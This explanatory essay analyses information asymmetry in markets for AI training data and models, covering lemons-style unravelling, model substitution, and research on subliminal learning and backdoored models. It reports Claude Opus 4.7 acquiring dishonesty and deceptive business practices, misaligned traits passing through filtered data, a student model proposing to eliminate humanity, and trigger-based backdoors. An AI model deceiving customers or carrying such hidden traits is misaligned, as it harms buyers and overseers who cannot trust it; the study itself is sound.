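# Information asymmetry and screening in markets for AI training data and models

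## What is being sold, and what can the buyer not see?

Information asymmetry exists when one side of a sale knows something about the good that the other does not. Economists have long studied it in the trade in used cars, repairs and medical treatment. It now also affects companies that develop artificial intelligence, because they buy many of their materials, including training data, practice tasks, finished models, and the use of models that run on someone else's computers. A buyer can count the records in a dataset or time a model's answers, but it is much harder to tell how the purchase will make a system behave. A hidden trait here means a disposition of a model, or an effect of a dataset on a model trained on it, that ordinary inspection does not show. Screening is anything the less informed side does to sort good sellers from bad ones, such as running tests or offering a choice of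 contracts.

### The goods

A modern language model is built from many kinds of data and labour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, lists public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Anthropic also hires workers through data platforms to choose between model responses, evaluate safety and deliberately attack the model. The card does not specify which of these Anthropic bought, but most of them are bought and sold.

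Synthetic data is material that an AI model has written or transformed. A supplier might start with human-written text and have a model rewrite it, expand it or produce new versions. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Synthetic Data as a Deal Asset* (2026) advises companies that acquire AI businesses to treat synthetic data as a separate asset class with its own checks. Preference data consists of records that each hold two or more responses to the same prompt and a mark for the better one. Developers use these records to train a model to give the kind of answer that raters favour.

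A training environment is a simulated task setting with an automatic grader. The model attempts the task, the grader scores the attempt, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The buyer of an environment therefore gets a system that reinforces whatever behaviour the grader scores highly, rather than finished examples of good behaviour.

Developers also sell models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the file can run, alter and study the model. Developers publish some weights (these are "open-weight" models) and license others privately. Access through an API (application programming interface) gives the buyer less. The customer pays for a named model, sends it text and sees only its answers, while the seller keeps the weights. Anthropic, for example, offers Opus 4.8 under the identifier "claude-opus-4-8" at $5 per million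 input tokens and $25 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one).

### How a trait gets into a model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Given a dataset D of prompts and responses, fine-tuning a model M adjusts its weights to make each response in D more likely after its prompt. The result is a new model, M_D. If another model wrote the responses, that model is called the teacher and M_D is called the student.

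Training data is meant to change a model's behaviour on the subject the data covers, but it can also change behaviour elsewhere. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) collects several known cases. Examples of insecure code made models misbehave on matters unrelated to code, and lists of outdated bird names led a model to answer as if it were the nineteenth century. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that does not mention the trait.

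Ye and colleagues also give a usable definition of such an effect. They choose a behaviour B and a set of prompts, most of which do not mention B. They sample answers from a model M, and a judge (in their case another language model) scores each answer 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 for how clearly it shows B. The average is the elicitation score, E_B(M). A dataset D counts as producing B if the score after fine-tuning on D, E_B(M_D), is above the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the score before fine-tuning, E_B(M).

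That comparison involves two models, which matters for trade because the trait depends on the model and the training recipe as well as the data. Ye and colleagues found thousands of datasets with side effects by testing candidates on a small model of 1.7 billion parameters, and many, but not all, of the effects carried over to models of other families and sizes. A supplier who tests a dataset on its own model therefore gets some evidence of how the dataset will affect the customer's model, but cannot be certain.

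A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a coding model might write sound programs except when the request names a certain company. Someone may have added this behaviour on purpose, and a buyer who never mentions the company will not see it.

Model-written data can be another hidden defect. Mayer Brown says that training on it indiscriminately can cause model collapse, in which rare features of the original material disappear and errors accumulate over successive rounds of training. The firm calls the result hidden "data debt", since a company may seem to have plenty of data when that data is making its models worse.

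### Before purchase, after use, or never

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when the buyer learns their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter give examples in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Petrol is an ordinary good, whose characteristics everyone knows. Clothes are search goods, because a shopper has to inspect them but can do so before paying. Wine is an experience good, because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it.

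Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge with confidence even after purchase. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a mechanic who replaces brake shoes too early. The new shoes work equally well whether or not the old ones were faulty, so the driver cannot tell from the braking whether the replacement was needed. A patient whose healthy appendix was removed has the same difficulty judging whether the surgery was necessary.

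Most products mix these classes, so Nelson, in *Advertising as Information*, wrote of search and experience qualities rather than classifying whole products. This approach suits AI goods better, since each has some features that a buyer can check at once and others that the buyer may never be able to check.

| Good | Checkable before purchase | Learned in use | Possibly never known |
|---|---|---|---|
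| Model-generated dataset | Size, format, subject, quality of a sample | Whether the trained model improves at the intended task | Whether a side effect elsewhere came from this dataset |
| Preference data | Number of comparisons, instructions to raters, how often raters agree | Whether users prefer the resulting model | Which other leanings of the raters the model absorbed |
| Training environment | Task descriptions, whether the grader runs | Whether scores rise | What else the model learned while pursuing the score |
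| Model weights | File size, architecture, results in a trial | Performance on the buyer's own work | Whether a backdoor exists whose trigger never came up |
| API access | Price, speed, sample answers | Usefulness of the answers | Whether the named model wrote each answer |

Datasets, preference data and environments are closest to the credence end because a developer mixes many sources in one training run. If the finished model misleads customers, the developer can see the behaviour but can't tell from it which supplier's material is responsible. To find out, the developer would have to retrain without each suspect source in turn and compare the results with the original model. The last column of the table therefore partly reflects the cost of retraining. A buyer with enough spare computing power could turn some credence qualities into experience qualities, though a backdoor with an unknown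 trigger would stay hidden even after considerable spending.

One advantage of buying weights is that the file stays the same, so a customer who becomes suspicious a year later can test exactly what it bought. An API customer has no fixed copy to test. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a similar position, in which customers still worry after paying that they were charged for a service they never received.

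Arrow (1962) pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that a buyer cannot judge what a piece of information is worth until it has the information, and by then it has no need to pay. This argument fits datasets and model weights closely, because a buyer given a full copy to inspect already has the product. Sellers respond by showing samples, or by keeping the weights and selling access to the model's outputs, and both leave the buyer with less to examine.

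Legal protection would ease Arrow's dilemma, because a seller with a firm property right can show its goods and sue anyone who copies them. That right is uncertain for synthetic data. Mayer Brown notes that under current US law, copyright in AI output depends on sufficient human authorship, and that the US Copyright Office does not generally regard prompts alone as enough. The firm advises owners of such data to rely on trade secrecy, with confidentiality agreements and access controls. A confidentiality agreement allows some inspection, but a seller whose claim depends on secrecy has good reason to limit it.

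Even inspecting a complete dataset would give a buyer only limited help. When Ye and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to read datasets and predict a behaviour that each would induce in a model, the researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is too low to class datasets as search goods, whose quality buyers can judge by inspection before purchase.

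### Who knows about the trait

The classes above describe only what the buyer can find out, but the remedy also depends on what the seller knows. Let t = 1 if a good has a harmful hidden trait and t = 0 otherwise, and let p be the buyer's estimate of the probability that t = 1.

In adverse selection, the seller knows t when the two sides agree on a price, but the buyer knows only p. For example, a data supplier may have seen its own test model become dishonest after training and not told the buyer. The price then reflects the average quality of goods on the market. Sellers of bad goods enter because this price is more than their goods are worth, while sellers of better goods are underpaid and leave. Truthful disclosure would fix this if buyers had a reason to believe it.

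Hidden action, which economists also call moral hazard, arises when the seller can still choose what to deliver after the parties sign. A supplier might win a contract with a sample from an expensive, careful teacher model and fill the later batches from a cheap one. An API provider might bill for one model and answer with a smaller one, which is called model substitution. Honest disclosure at the time of sale can't prevent this because the seller hasn't yet chosen what to deliver, so the buyer needs some way to check deliveries.

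In shared ignorance, neither side knows t. Both put the probability of the trait at about p, so the buyer learns nothing about it even if the seller answers every question truthfully. New information helps, whether from tests or from a better understanding of how training generalises. So does an agreement about who bears the loss if the trait turns up.

The contract terms that Mayer Brown recommends for acquisitions treat these problems differently. One term addresses hidden action by barring the company being acquired from generating new synthetic data with materially different models or methods between signing and closing, unless the buyer consents. Another would have the company represent that its quality-control testing has found no material defect in its synthetic datasets. A seller whose tests found a defect could not honestly sign this, but one whose tests missed it could, because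 the representation would still be true.

A seller's ignorance of a defect can also turn into adverse selection if the seller runs a new test and doesn't disclose a bad result. A seller that expects a bad result may prefer not to run the test, particularly if its contract covers only defects it has found. A buyer looking at an untested dataset may have trouble telling whether the seller avoided testing it on purpose.

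### The business-skills training of Claude Opus 4.7

The development of Claude Opus 4.7, the predecessor of Opus 4.8, is a documented case of probably innocent ignorance. Anthropic had trained the model in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, meaning other AI systems that try to cheat it. In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic reports discovering that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and removing it for Opus 4.8. Anthropic does not date the discovery there, but Ye and colleagues place it after deployment and say the data looked like ordinary training material unrelated to the effect. This was Anthropic's own training rather than a reported purchase, so no vendor was withholding information. Anthropic had the fullest access to the material and the model, and still released Opus 4.7 with the side effect.

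Anyone who judged the business-skills training by profit would also have missed the problem and rated the training a success. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. At the "Max" setting for reasoning effort, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. At "High", they finished with $7,971 and $5,787 respectively. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 did not repeat its predecessor's misaligned behaviour in the simulation, but was easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

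It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the missing training. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 at Max used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it had to compress its memory of earlier events more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it forgot things as a result. That could explain much of the poor result at Max, but less of the smaller gap at High. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly suspects that dropping the training also weakened the model's resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. Anthropic measured some loss of robustness to prompt injection before it applied its safeguards, but it has not tied the loss to the dropped training.

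The business-skills training "contributed" to the behaviour but need not have been its only source, because Andon Labs had also seen deceptive business practices in Opus 4.6 and in Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. Anthropic could remove the training component and examine the next model, but other things had also changed between the two versions, which weakened the evidence. An outside customer who had bought the same material from a vendor and mixed it with a dozen other purchases would have had even weaker evidence. The vendor could have handed over every task and test score in good faith, and the scores would have looked excellent.

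## What do hidden traits do to prices and to who stays in the market?

A buyer who cannot tell a good dataset from a bad one will offer the same price for both, called the pooling price, based on average quality. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) illustrates the possible effects with second-hand cars (a "lemon" is American slang for a car that turns out to be bad). A seller of good cars bears the full cost of their quality, but most of the benefit goes to other sellers, whose cars are priced by the same average. Some sellers of good cars therefore withdraw, which lowers the average quality and, with it, the price.

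### Akerlof's model

In Akerlof's main example, the quality of cars, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a potential buyer values it at 1.5x, so every sale would leave both sides better off. Owners know the quality of their own cars, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. The market then works as follows:

1. At a price P, owners offer only the cars that are worth P or less to them.
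2. The quality of those cars runs evenly from 0 to P, so the average is P/2.
3. A buyer values the average car on sale at 1.5 × P/2, or 0.75P.
4. Since 0.75P is less than P, nobody buys. Above a price of 2 every car is on sale, but the average one is still worth only 1.5 to a buyer.

No cars sell at any price, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does. If both sides could see quality, trade would create an average gain of half a unit per car, provided buyers had enough money. The same would be true if neither side could see it, because owners and buyers would then expect the same average quality. In this model, the loss therefore comes from one side knowing more than the other, not from ignorance alone. Akerlof counts the lost trades as part of the cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

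CORE Econ's *Asymmetric information*, a textbook unit, shows the same process step by step. Ten cars are worth $0, $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $9,000, and each owner will sell for anything above half the car's value. Buyers first offer the average, $4,500, and the owner of the best car withdraws. The average of the rest is $4,000, so the owner of the next-best car withdraws too, and this continues until only the worthless car is left. In another of the unit's examples, however, six cars are worth $9,000 each and four are worth nothing, buyers offer the average of $5,400, and every owner accepts.

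Whether a market unravels therefore depends on the numbers. *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* (2026) makes the more general point that two markets with the same average quality can deteriorate at different speeds and stop at different levels, depending on how quality is distributed around the average.

### Clean and tainted datasets

Suppose that a clean dataset is worth 100 to a developer and costs 60 to make. A tainted one, meaning one with a harmful hidden trait, costs only 10, perhaps because the supplier used a cheap teacher model and skipped the checks. It is worth minus 50 to the developer, who will have to retrain the model when the trait shows up. Each supplier knows which kind it is selling. If a share q of the datasets on offer is tainted, a developer who buys one at random expects it to be worth

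100(1 − q) − 50q = 100 − 150q.

The developer will pay at most 100 − 150q. Clean suppliers cover their costs only if that is at least 60, so q can be at most 40/150, or about 0.27.

| Share tainted (q) | Highest pooling price | Clean supplier's profit | Tainted supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 85 | 25 | 75 |
| 0.20 | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 62.5 | 2.5 | 52.5 |
| 0.30 | 55, if clean suppliers stayed | −5, so they leave | No sales |

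Once the clean suppliers leave, every remaining dataset is tainted. The developer would not take one even for free, so trade stops. This outcome is harsher than in Akerlof's market, where no car has a negative value. If a tainted dataset were weak, and worth 20 instead of minus 50, clean suppliers would stay until q reached 0.5, and after they left, weak datasets would still trade at a price of 20. If retraining were so expensive that a tainted dataset was worth minus 200, clean suppliers would leave when q passed 0.13, so a rare trait can close a market if it does enough harm.

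Some of the lost trade would have been worthwhile even with the tainted datasets included. Each clean sale creates 40 of value (100 minus 60), and each tainted sale destroys 60 (a loss of 50 for the developer and 10 in production costs). At q = 0.3, the average sale would create 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10. Buying at random destroys value on average only when q exceeds 0.4, but clean suppliers leave well before then.

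A market below the threshold may not stay there. At q = 0.2, a tainted supplier earns six times as much per dataset as a clean one, so new suppliers have a reason to enter with tainted datasets, which would raise q. Anything that let developers reject some tainted datasets before paying, such as a test, would lower the tainted share of the datasets they buy.

The example depends on suppliers knowing whether their data is tainted. Suppose the taint is accidental, every dataset costs 60 to make, and nobody can tell which ones are affected. The highest price is still 100 − 150q, but it no longer separates clean suppliers from tainted ones, because they all face the same decision. They all stop when q passes 0.27, at which point the average dataset is no longer worth making. There is no adverse selection, although buyers and sellers would still gain from knowing more.

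*Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* (2024) applies Akerlof's logic to training data. Several data owners pool their samples to train models, and each knows the quality of its own data. An owner of poor data can make the shared model worse, so an owner of good data may prefer to leave and train alone. Each such departure lowers the average quality of the remaining data, which may lead more owners to leave. In the worst case, only the owner of the poorest data remains. No one pays for quality in this setting, so the problem can occur without a market with posted prices.

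### What the example leaves out

The dataset example makes several simplifying assumptions. Developers know q but nothing about individual suppliers, and every sale is a one-off between strangers. Developers compete until the price reaches the expected value. There are no tests or warranties, each dataset sells once, and suppliers decide whether to sell before spending anything on production.

The assumptions about production and copying matter a great deal for data. A hospital or software company whose records built up in the course of business has already paid for most of them. It may still sell at 55, or even at 20, prices at which a company that makes datasets to order would have left the market. Data is also cheap to copy. If a clean supplier could sell the same dataset to two developers, its production cost would be 30 per sale, and it could stay in the market with q as low as 70/150,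 or about 0.47. A developer that insists on exclusive data gives up this protection against clean suppliers leaving, though it may have good competitive reasons.

In *Neither Consent nor Property*, Zhang and Zhu (2025) simulate the Chinese data market, drawing on their fieldwork from 2022 to 2025. They describe a dataset's value as hard to verify before purchase and say it varies widely between buyers. In their account, buyers who cannot check quality rely heavily on the seller's reputation. Akerlof had already listed brand names among the institutions that counteract the lemons problem, because disappointed customers can retaliate by not buying again.

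The threat of losing future sales deters a supplier from cheating only if the developer is likely enough to trace bad data back to it. Suppose a trusted supplier sells a dataset every quarter at 100, earns 40 on each sale, and values each future sale at 90% of the one before. Delivering a tainted dataset would save it 50 in production costs. If the developer traces the problem to the supplier and never buys again, the supplier loses future profits worth 40 × (0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 360. Cheating is therefore unprofitable when the chance of being traced is above 50/360, or about 14%. A developer who mixes a dozen sources in one training run may struggle to trace even that share of bad deliveries.

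Having only a few large buyers helps in some ways. A large developer can keep records on each supplier, so that good work raises the price that supplier gets instead of the market average. The developer can also spread the cost of testing over many purchases. But a developer with no rivals can set the price. In a one-off sale it would offer 60, because any lower offer would attract only tainted datasets. Repeating that offer every quarter would be a mistake, because a supplier who earns nothing from honest sales has no future profit to lose by cheating. Under the assumptions above, the developer would have to pay almost 66 to make honesty worthwhile, even if it caught every bad delivery.

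*Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) models repeated dealing between one buyer and one seller, in which each underpayment lowers the chance that the seller stays. Underpaying can raise the buyer's total gains for a limited time, but a buyer who cares enough about the future does better by paying more. Zhang and colleagues compare the result to a market for lemons, although both sides in their model can see what the data is worth. Good suppliers can apparently leave because a powerful buyer pays too little, even when quality isn't hidden. An outsider who saw only falling prices and departing suppliers would have trouble telling whether the cause was hidden quality or a buyer's underpayment.

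### How large the effect is for used cars

The used-car market, Akerlof's example, did not disappear. In *Durables and lemons*, Blundell, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much hidden quality costs sellers of used cars, using Danish registers that link cars to their owners' income and wealth from 1992 to 2009. They define the "lemons penalty" as the gap between the average value of all cars owned for a given time and the price dealers pay for such cars.

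After one year, the average car was worth 81% of its purchase price, but dealers paid only 69%. The penalty for selling was therefore 12% of the purchase price, on top of 19% in ordinary depreciation. The penalty fell to 6% after two years and then to 2–3%. It also discourages trade, and in the estimated model owners sell only about 5% of cars in the first year.

No register records a car's true condition, so Blundell and colleagues inferred the penalty using a model of household saving and car ownership, relying in particular on how long people keep their cars before selling. An earlier version of the study, by Low, Blundell and colleagues, put the first-year penalty at 18%, so the figure depends on modelling choices. Blundell and colleagues cite one previous study that found no adverse selection among Corvettes sold on eBay and another that found it in Swiss used-car sales.

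The study's explanation for why the market survives seems more useful here than the percentage. Some households sell good cars because they have lost income and need cash, and others because they want a new car, which raises the average quality on sale. When the researchers cut the variance of lasting income shocks in their model to a quarter of its estimated level, these sales became rarer, owners sold fewer than 1% of cars in the first year, and the penalty rose above 20%. Dealers also help, because the model assumes that their short warranties solve the problem of hidden quality for people who buy used cars, so the households that sell to dealers bear the penalty.

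The closest equivalents in the data trade are probably companies that sell for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a failing start-up raising cash or a business with old records it no longer needs. A company that exists to make training data has no such reason to accept a bad price. This suggests that, other things being equal, adverse selection should be more severe for made-to-order data than for data that already exists.

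However, no register like the Danish one exists for datasets. Most data sales are negotiated privately, and Zhang and Zhu point out that researchers have no public record of prices or quantities. The 12% figure shows that a lemons problem can be costly without destroying a market, but it is a poor estimate of the discount on synthetic data. A bad used car still has some value as transport or scrap, while a tainted dataset can cost the buyer far more than its price.

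### An experiment with AI lemons

Researchers can hold prices and quality fixed in an experiment to isolate how buyers react. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) recruited 330 people online and gave each of them 30 decisions. Participants decided whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, about ten cents.

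The researchers varied how many of the ten systems were lemons (three, six or nine) and what information participants received. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy label. A low label always meant a lemon, but a third of lemons had a high label. A separate group of 30 people, who faced nine lemons out of ten, also saw a data-quality score that let them identify the good system with certainty.

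Erlei and colleagues compared these choices with those of someone who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises expected earnings. When six of the ten systems are lemons, a system picked at random earns 13.5 coins on average, less than the 16.5 coins that the researchers expected people to earn on their own. Four of the six lemons have low labels. Ruling those out leaves four good systems and two lemons, which raises the expected earnings from delegation to 19.5 coins and makes it the better choice. With three lemons, delegation is the better choice even without labels, and with nine it is better only under full information.

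Real participants adjusted how often they delegated in the right direction, but too little. They delegated too rarely when lemons were scarce and too often when lemons were common, and their estimates of the number of lemons hardly improved over the 30 rounds. Accuracy labels had no clear effect on how often people delegated. The labels did help people choose better systems, which raised their earnings per ten decisions by 36 coins with three lemons and 24 with six, or roughly one extra correct answer. With nine lemons, the gain was 8 coins and was not statistically significant.

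Full information added 91 coins per ten decisions in the pool with nine lemons. But these participants delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although they could see which system was right 90% of the time, and lost an average of 147 coins as a result. The exact size of that loss is uncertain because the figure comes from a single group of 30 people. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons for the low delegation. Demand may therefore not recover as soon as sellers disclose everything.

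The experiment tests only the buyers' half of Akerlof's argument. Prices were fixed and no seller could leave, so it could not show whether good systems would disappear. If buyers in a real market reacted as slowly as these participants, the price would fall more slowly as lemons spread. Good sellers might then stay longer, but bad sellers would also benefit.

The experiment is even weaker evidence about companies that buy data or models. A developer can employ specialists, run its own tests and compare suppliers over months, while the participants had a few seconds' worth of labels and small stakes. Some participants may have kept decisions for themselves because they liked making them, a motive that is less likely to explain a company's purchasing.

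The accuracy scores are a bigger obstacle to applying the results to hidden traits. A lemon in the experiment gave wrong answers most of the time, and participants learned after every decision whether the answer was correct, whereas a model with a backdoor might be right as often as a clean one until the trigger appears. Participants also knew that a third of lemons carried a high label, which allowed the Bayesian calculation. A developer looking at a seller's benchmark scores doesn't know what share of harmful models would score just as well.

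### When the buyer knows more

In the cases so far, the seller knows more about quality than the buyer. He, Yang and Zhao (2026) argue in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* that the buyer knows more when the product is pretraining data, the large body of material used in the first stage of training a model. A developer can train small models on a sample to estimate how much the full dataset would help. A publisher or archive usually lacks the computers and expertise to do this, so it has only a rough idea of what its data is worth for training.

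In their basic model, a dataset is of high or low quality. The buyer observes the quality, and the seller receives a signal of it that is correct with probability γ. If the buyer can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it offers a price equal to the seller's cost, whatever the quality, and keeps the whole gain from trade. Because this pooling price is the same for both qualities, it reveals nothing to the seller about which one the dataset has. Akerlof's market also has a pooling price, but there it arises because the buyer cannot observe quality.

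Sellers who can set their own prices do better, but the buyer still has an advantage. Suppose that high-quality data is worth 100, low-quality data is worth 70, the two are equally common, and sellers' signals about their own data are right 80% of the time. A seller with a bad signal thinks there is a 20% chance that its data is good and asks for 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 70 = 76. If the data is good, the buyer gains 24. A seller with a good signal asks for 94, so the buyer gains only 6 on good data. The buyer therefore looks for what He and colleagues call "hidden gems", good datasets whose owners underrate them. In this example one dataset in ten is a hidden gem, so a buyer with 20 suppliers can expect to find two.

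He and colleagues conclude that this cherry-picking could reduce the long-run supply of good data, because the people who make it don't receive its full value. They propose remedies including independent quality certification, which would help sellers here, whereas in Akerlof's market the buyer needs the information. They also show that the buyer's advantage can persist when testing is costly and when sellers have strong bargaining power.

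He and colleagues assume that even low-quality data is worth more to the buyer than it costs to supply, which limits how far the argument extends to hidden traits. They chose this assumption to set aside market breakdown and concentrate on who gets the gains. A tainted dataset worth minus 50 violates it. In the main version of their model, the buyer also sees quality perfectly, and quality means how efficiently the data improves an AI model's capability.

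Other recent models assign the private information differently because they are about different attributes. In *Selling Training Data* (2026), the buyer privately knows how well a model trained on its existing data performs, and so how much it would gain from more data. In *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (2026), each seller privately knows how noisy its data is. In *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026), the buyer likewise cannot see quality before purchase. A single dataset can involve all of these at once, so the buyer may know more about one attribute and the seller more about another.

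The buyer probably knows more about how much a dataset will improve its model, how much of the data duplicates what it already has, and how well the data suits its next training run. The seller is likely to know more about the data's history, including which teacher model it used, which checks it skipped, whether an earlier customer complained, and whether someone planted a backdoor on the seller's instructions. The seller also decides what to put in later deliveries. The buyer can't learn all this from pilot training, though it may find clues if it looks for the right behaviour.

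Both the supplier and the developer may be unaware of accidental side effects. A developer could discover one in a pilot run, and would then know more than the supplier, but only if it measured the relevant behaviour and the effect appeared in the small model used for the pilot. Measuring only capability could make the problem worse. For example, a buyer who judged the business-skills training of Claude Opus 4.7 by the model's vending-machine earnings might have offered more for it.

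Better information on the buyer's side does not necessarily end adverse selection, either. *Lemonade from Lemons* (2023) finds that when an informed buyer faces an uninformed seller, adverse selection occurs whenever the goods that the buyer values more also cost the seller more. In that case, if a supplier posted one price for all its datasets, developers would take the ones that cost the most to supply and leave the rest.

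A careful supplier of made-to-order data could face both problems in the same sale. Suppose a developer learns from pilot runs that a dataset would be worth 100 if clean, but a tainted one would perform just as well in those runs. The developer still can't pay more than 100 − 150q, because the runs can't detect taint. If the supplier doesn't know how well the runs went, it may accept even less.

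## Can a buyer find a hidden trait by reading the data?

The easiest way to check a dataset is to read it or have a language model read it. This works when the unwanted behaviour appears in the text, for example when the sample answers flatter the user. It works less well when ordinary text changes a model in ways the text's subject does not suggest. In the most extreme known cases, the data is about an unrelated subject and never mentions the trait.

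### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, demonstrated such a case. Their experiments follow these steps:

1. Make a teacher from a base model, either by instructing it to have a trait, such as a love of owls, or by fine-tuning it.
2. Ask the teacher for data on an unrelated subject, such as continuations of a list of numbers.
3. Discard any response that refers to the trait or breaks a strict format.
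4. Fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining data.
5. Ask the student questions that would reveal the trait, such as what its favourite animal is.

In the owl experiment, the student saw only lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the version of the study published in Nature, reports that students based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. Control students, whose teacher had no favourite, named those animals or trees 12% of the time. The control was needed because training on lists of numbers could by itself change how a model talks about animals.

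Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from number lists produced by teachers that gave malicious answers. Students trained on the filtered lists still gave unethical and dangerous answers. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* quotes a student that proposed to end suffering by "eliminating humanity".

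Traits also passed to the student when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems, which are much closer to what developers buy than random numbers are. In one test, Cloud and colleagues kept only a misaligned teacher's solutions that had correct answers and showed no sign of misalignment. A student trained on these solutions still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

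Cloud and colleagues then looked for the traits by inspecting many examples themselves, asking language models to classify the data, and giving models examples to learn from within the prompt. None of these methods worked reliably. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that generated the numbers did no better than chance at picking out the ones associated with a trait. In the same article, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filtering had left some meaningful references in the data.

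An independent reproduction makes that less likely for the number lists. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple statistical classifier to separate a panda-loving teacher's numbers from a control teacher's. Given one sequence from each, the classifier would identify the panda-loving teacher's about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A difference too faint to see in one sequence could still add up over thousands, but to measure it, a buyer would need comparable data from the same model without the trait.

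### Why imitation carries the trait along

Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights in the direction that most reduces its error. Cloud and colleagues proved that if the student and teacher start from the same weights, one small enough step of this training on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about.

A simplified version shows why. Let w be the shared starting weights and w + d the teacher's weights, so that d is everything that changed when the teacher acquired its trait. If d is small, the teacher's output on some input differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. To shrink the squared difference, gradient descent moves the student's weights by a small multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between this move and the teacher's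 own change is a multiple of

dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which cannot be negative. A student that imitates the teacher's numbers therefore also moves some way along d, the same change that gave the teacher its love of owls. The exception is when Jd is zero, meaning that the teacher's change has no effect on its output for that input.

If the student starts from different weights, a different matrix relates changes in its weights to changes in its outputs. The overlap can then be positive or negative, so the guarantee no longer holds.

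The theorem covers a single small step, while real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps. It also does not show how much of the trait the student acquires, since the student could become more like the teacher mostly in other respects. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect in a much simpler system, where a small student network learned to classify handwritten digits from its teacher even though its training included neither images of digits nor the teacher's scores for the digit classes.

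The experiments with language models mostly fit the theorem's condition. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open-weight model. This is also evidence against Hickok's explanation, because a leftover reference to owls should affect any model that trains on it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other. Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, or saved state of a model. The Nature version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore states the condition as the teacher and student having the same or "behaviourally matched" base models.

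The same dataset can harm one customer's model without affecting another's. Suppose a supplier generates data with an open-weight model that has a bad trait. Customers who fine-tune that same model are the most exposed. A customer who trains a different model may see no problem and honestly give the supplier a good reference.

### The dispute over scope

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the main result in open-weight models but found that its strength varied widely. One Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student. Yet some Qwen students were less likely than the control to name their teacher's favourite animal, including when that animal was the elephant, dog or tiger. Mistral's Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

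A stronger challenge came from Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap and popular method of fine-tuning. Instead of adjusting a large matrix of weights W₀ directly, the developer freezes it and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the new weights are

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can take, and α sets its size. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights without this limit.

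Nief and colleagues trained student models on 10,000 number lists at LoRA ranks up to 512, mainly using Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma 3 4B. Transfer was weak at very low ranks, then rose to a peak and fell as the rank increased. The love of cats transferred best at rank 8 and the love of eagles at rank 64. Neither transferred under full fine-tuning. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile product of the LoRA settings.

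The trait often appeared only when the student was given the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) as in training. In one test, a student of a teacher that favored wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers with the original system prompt. With no system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%.

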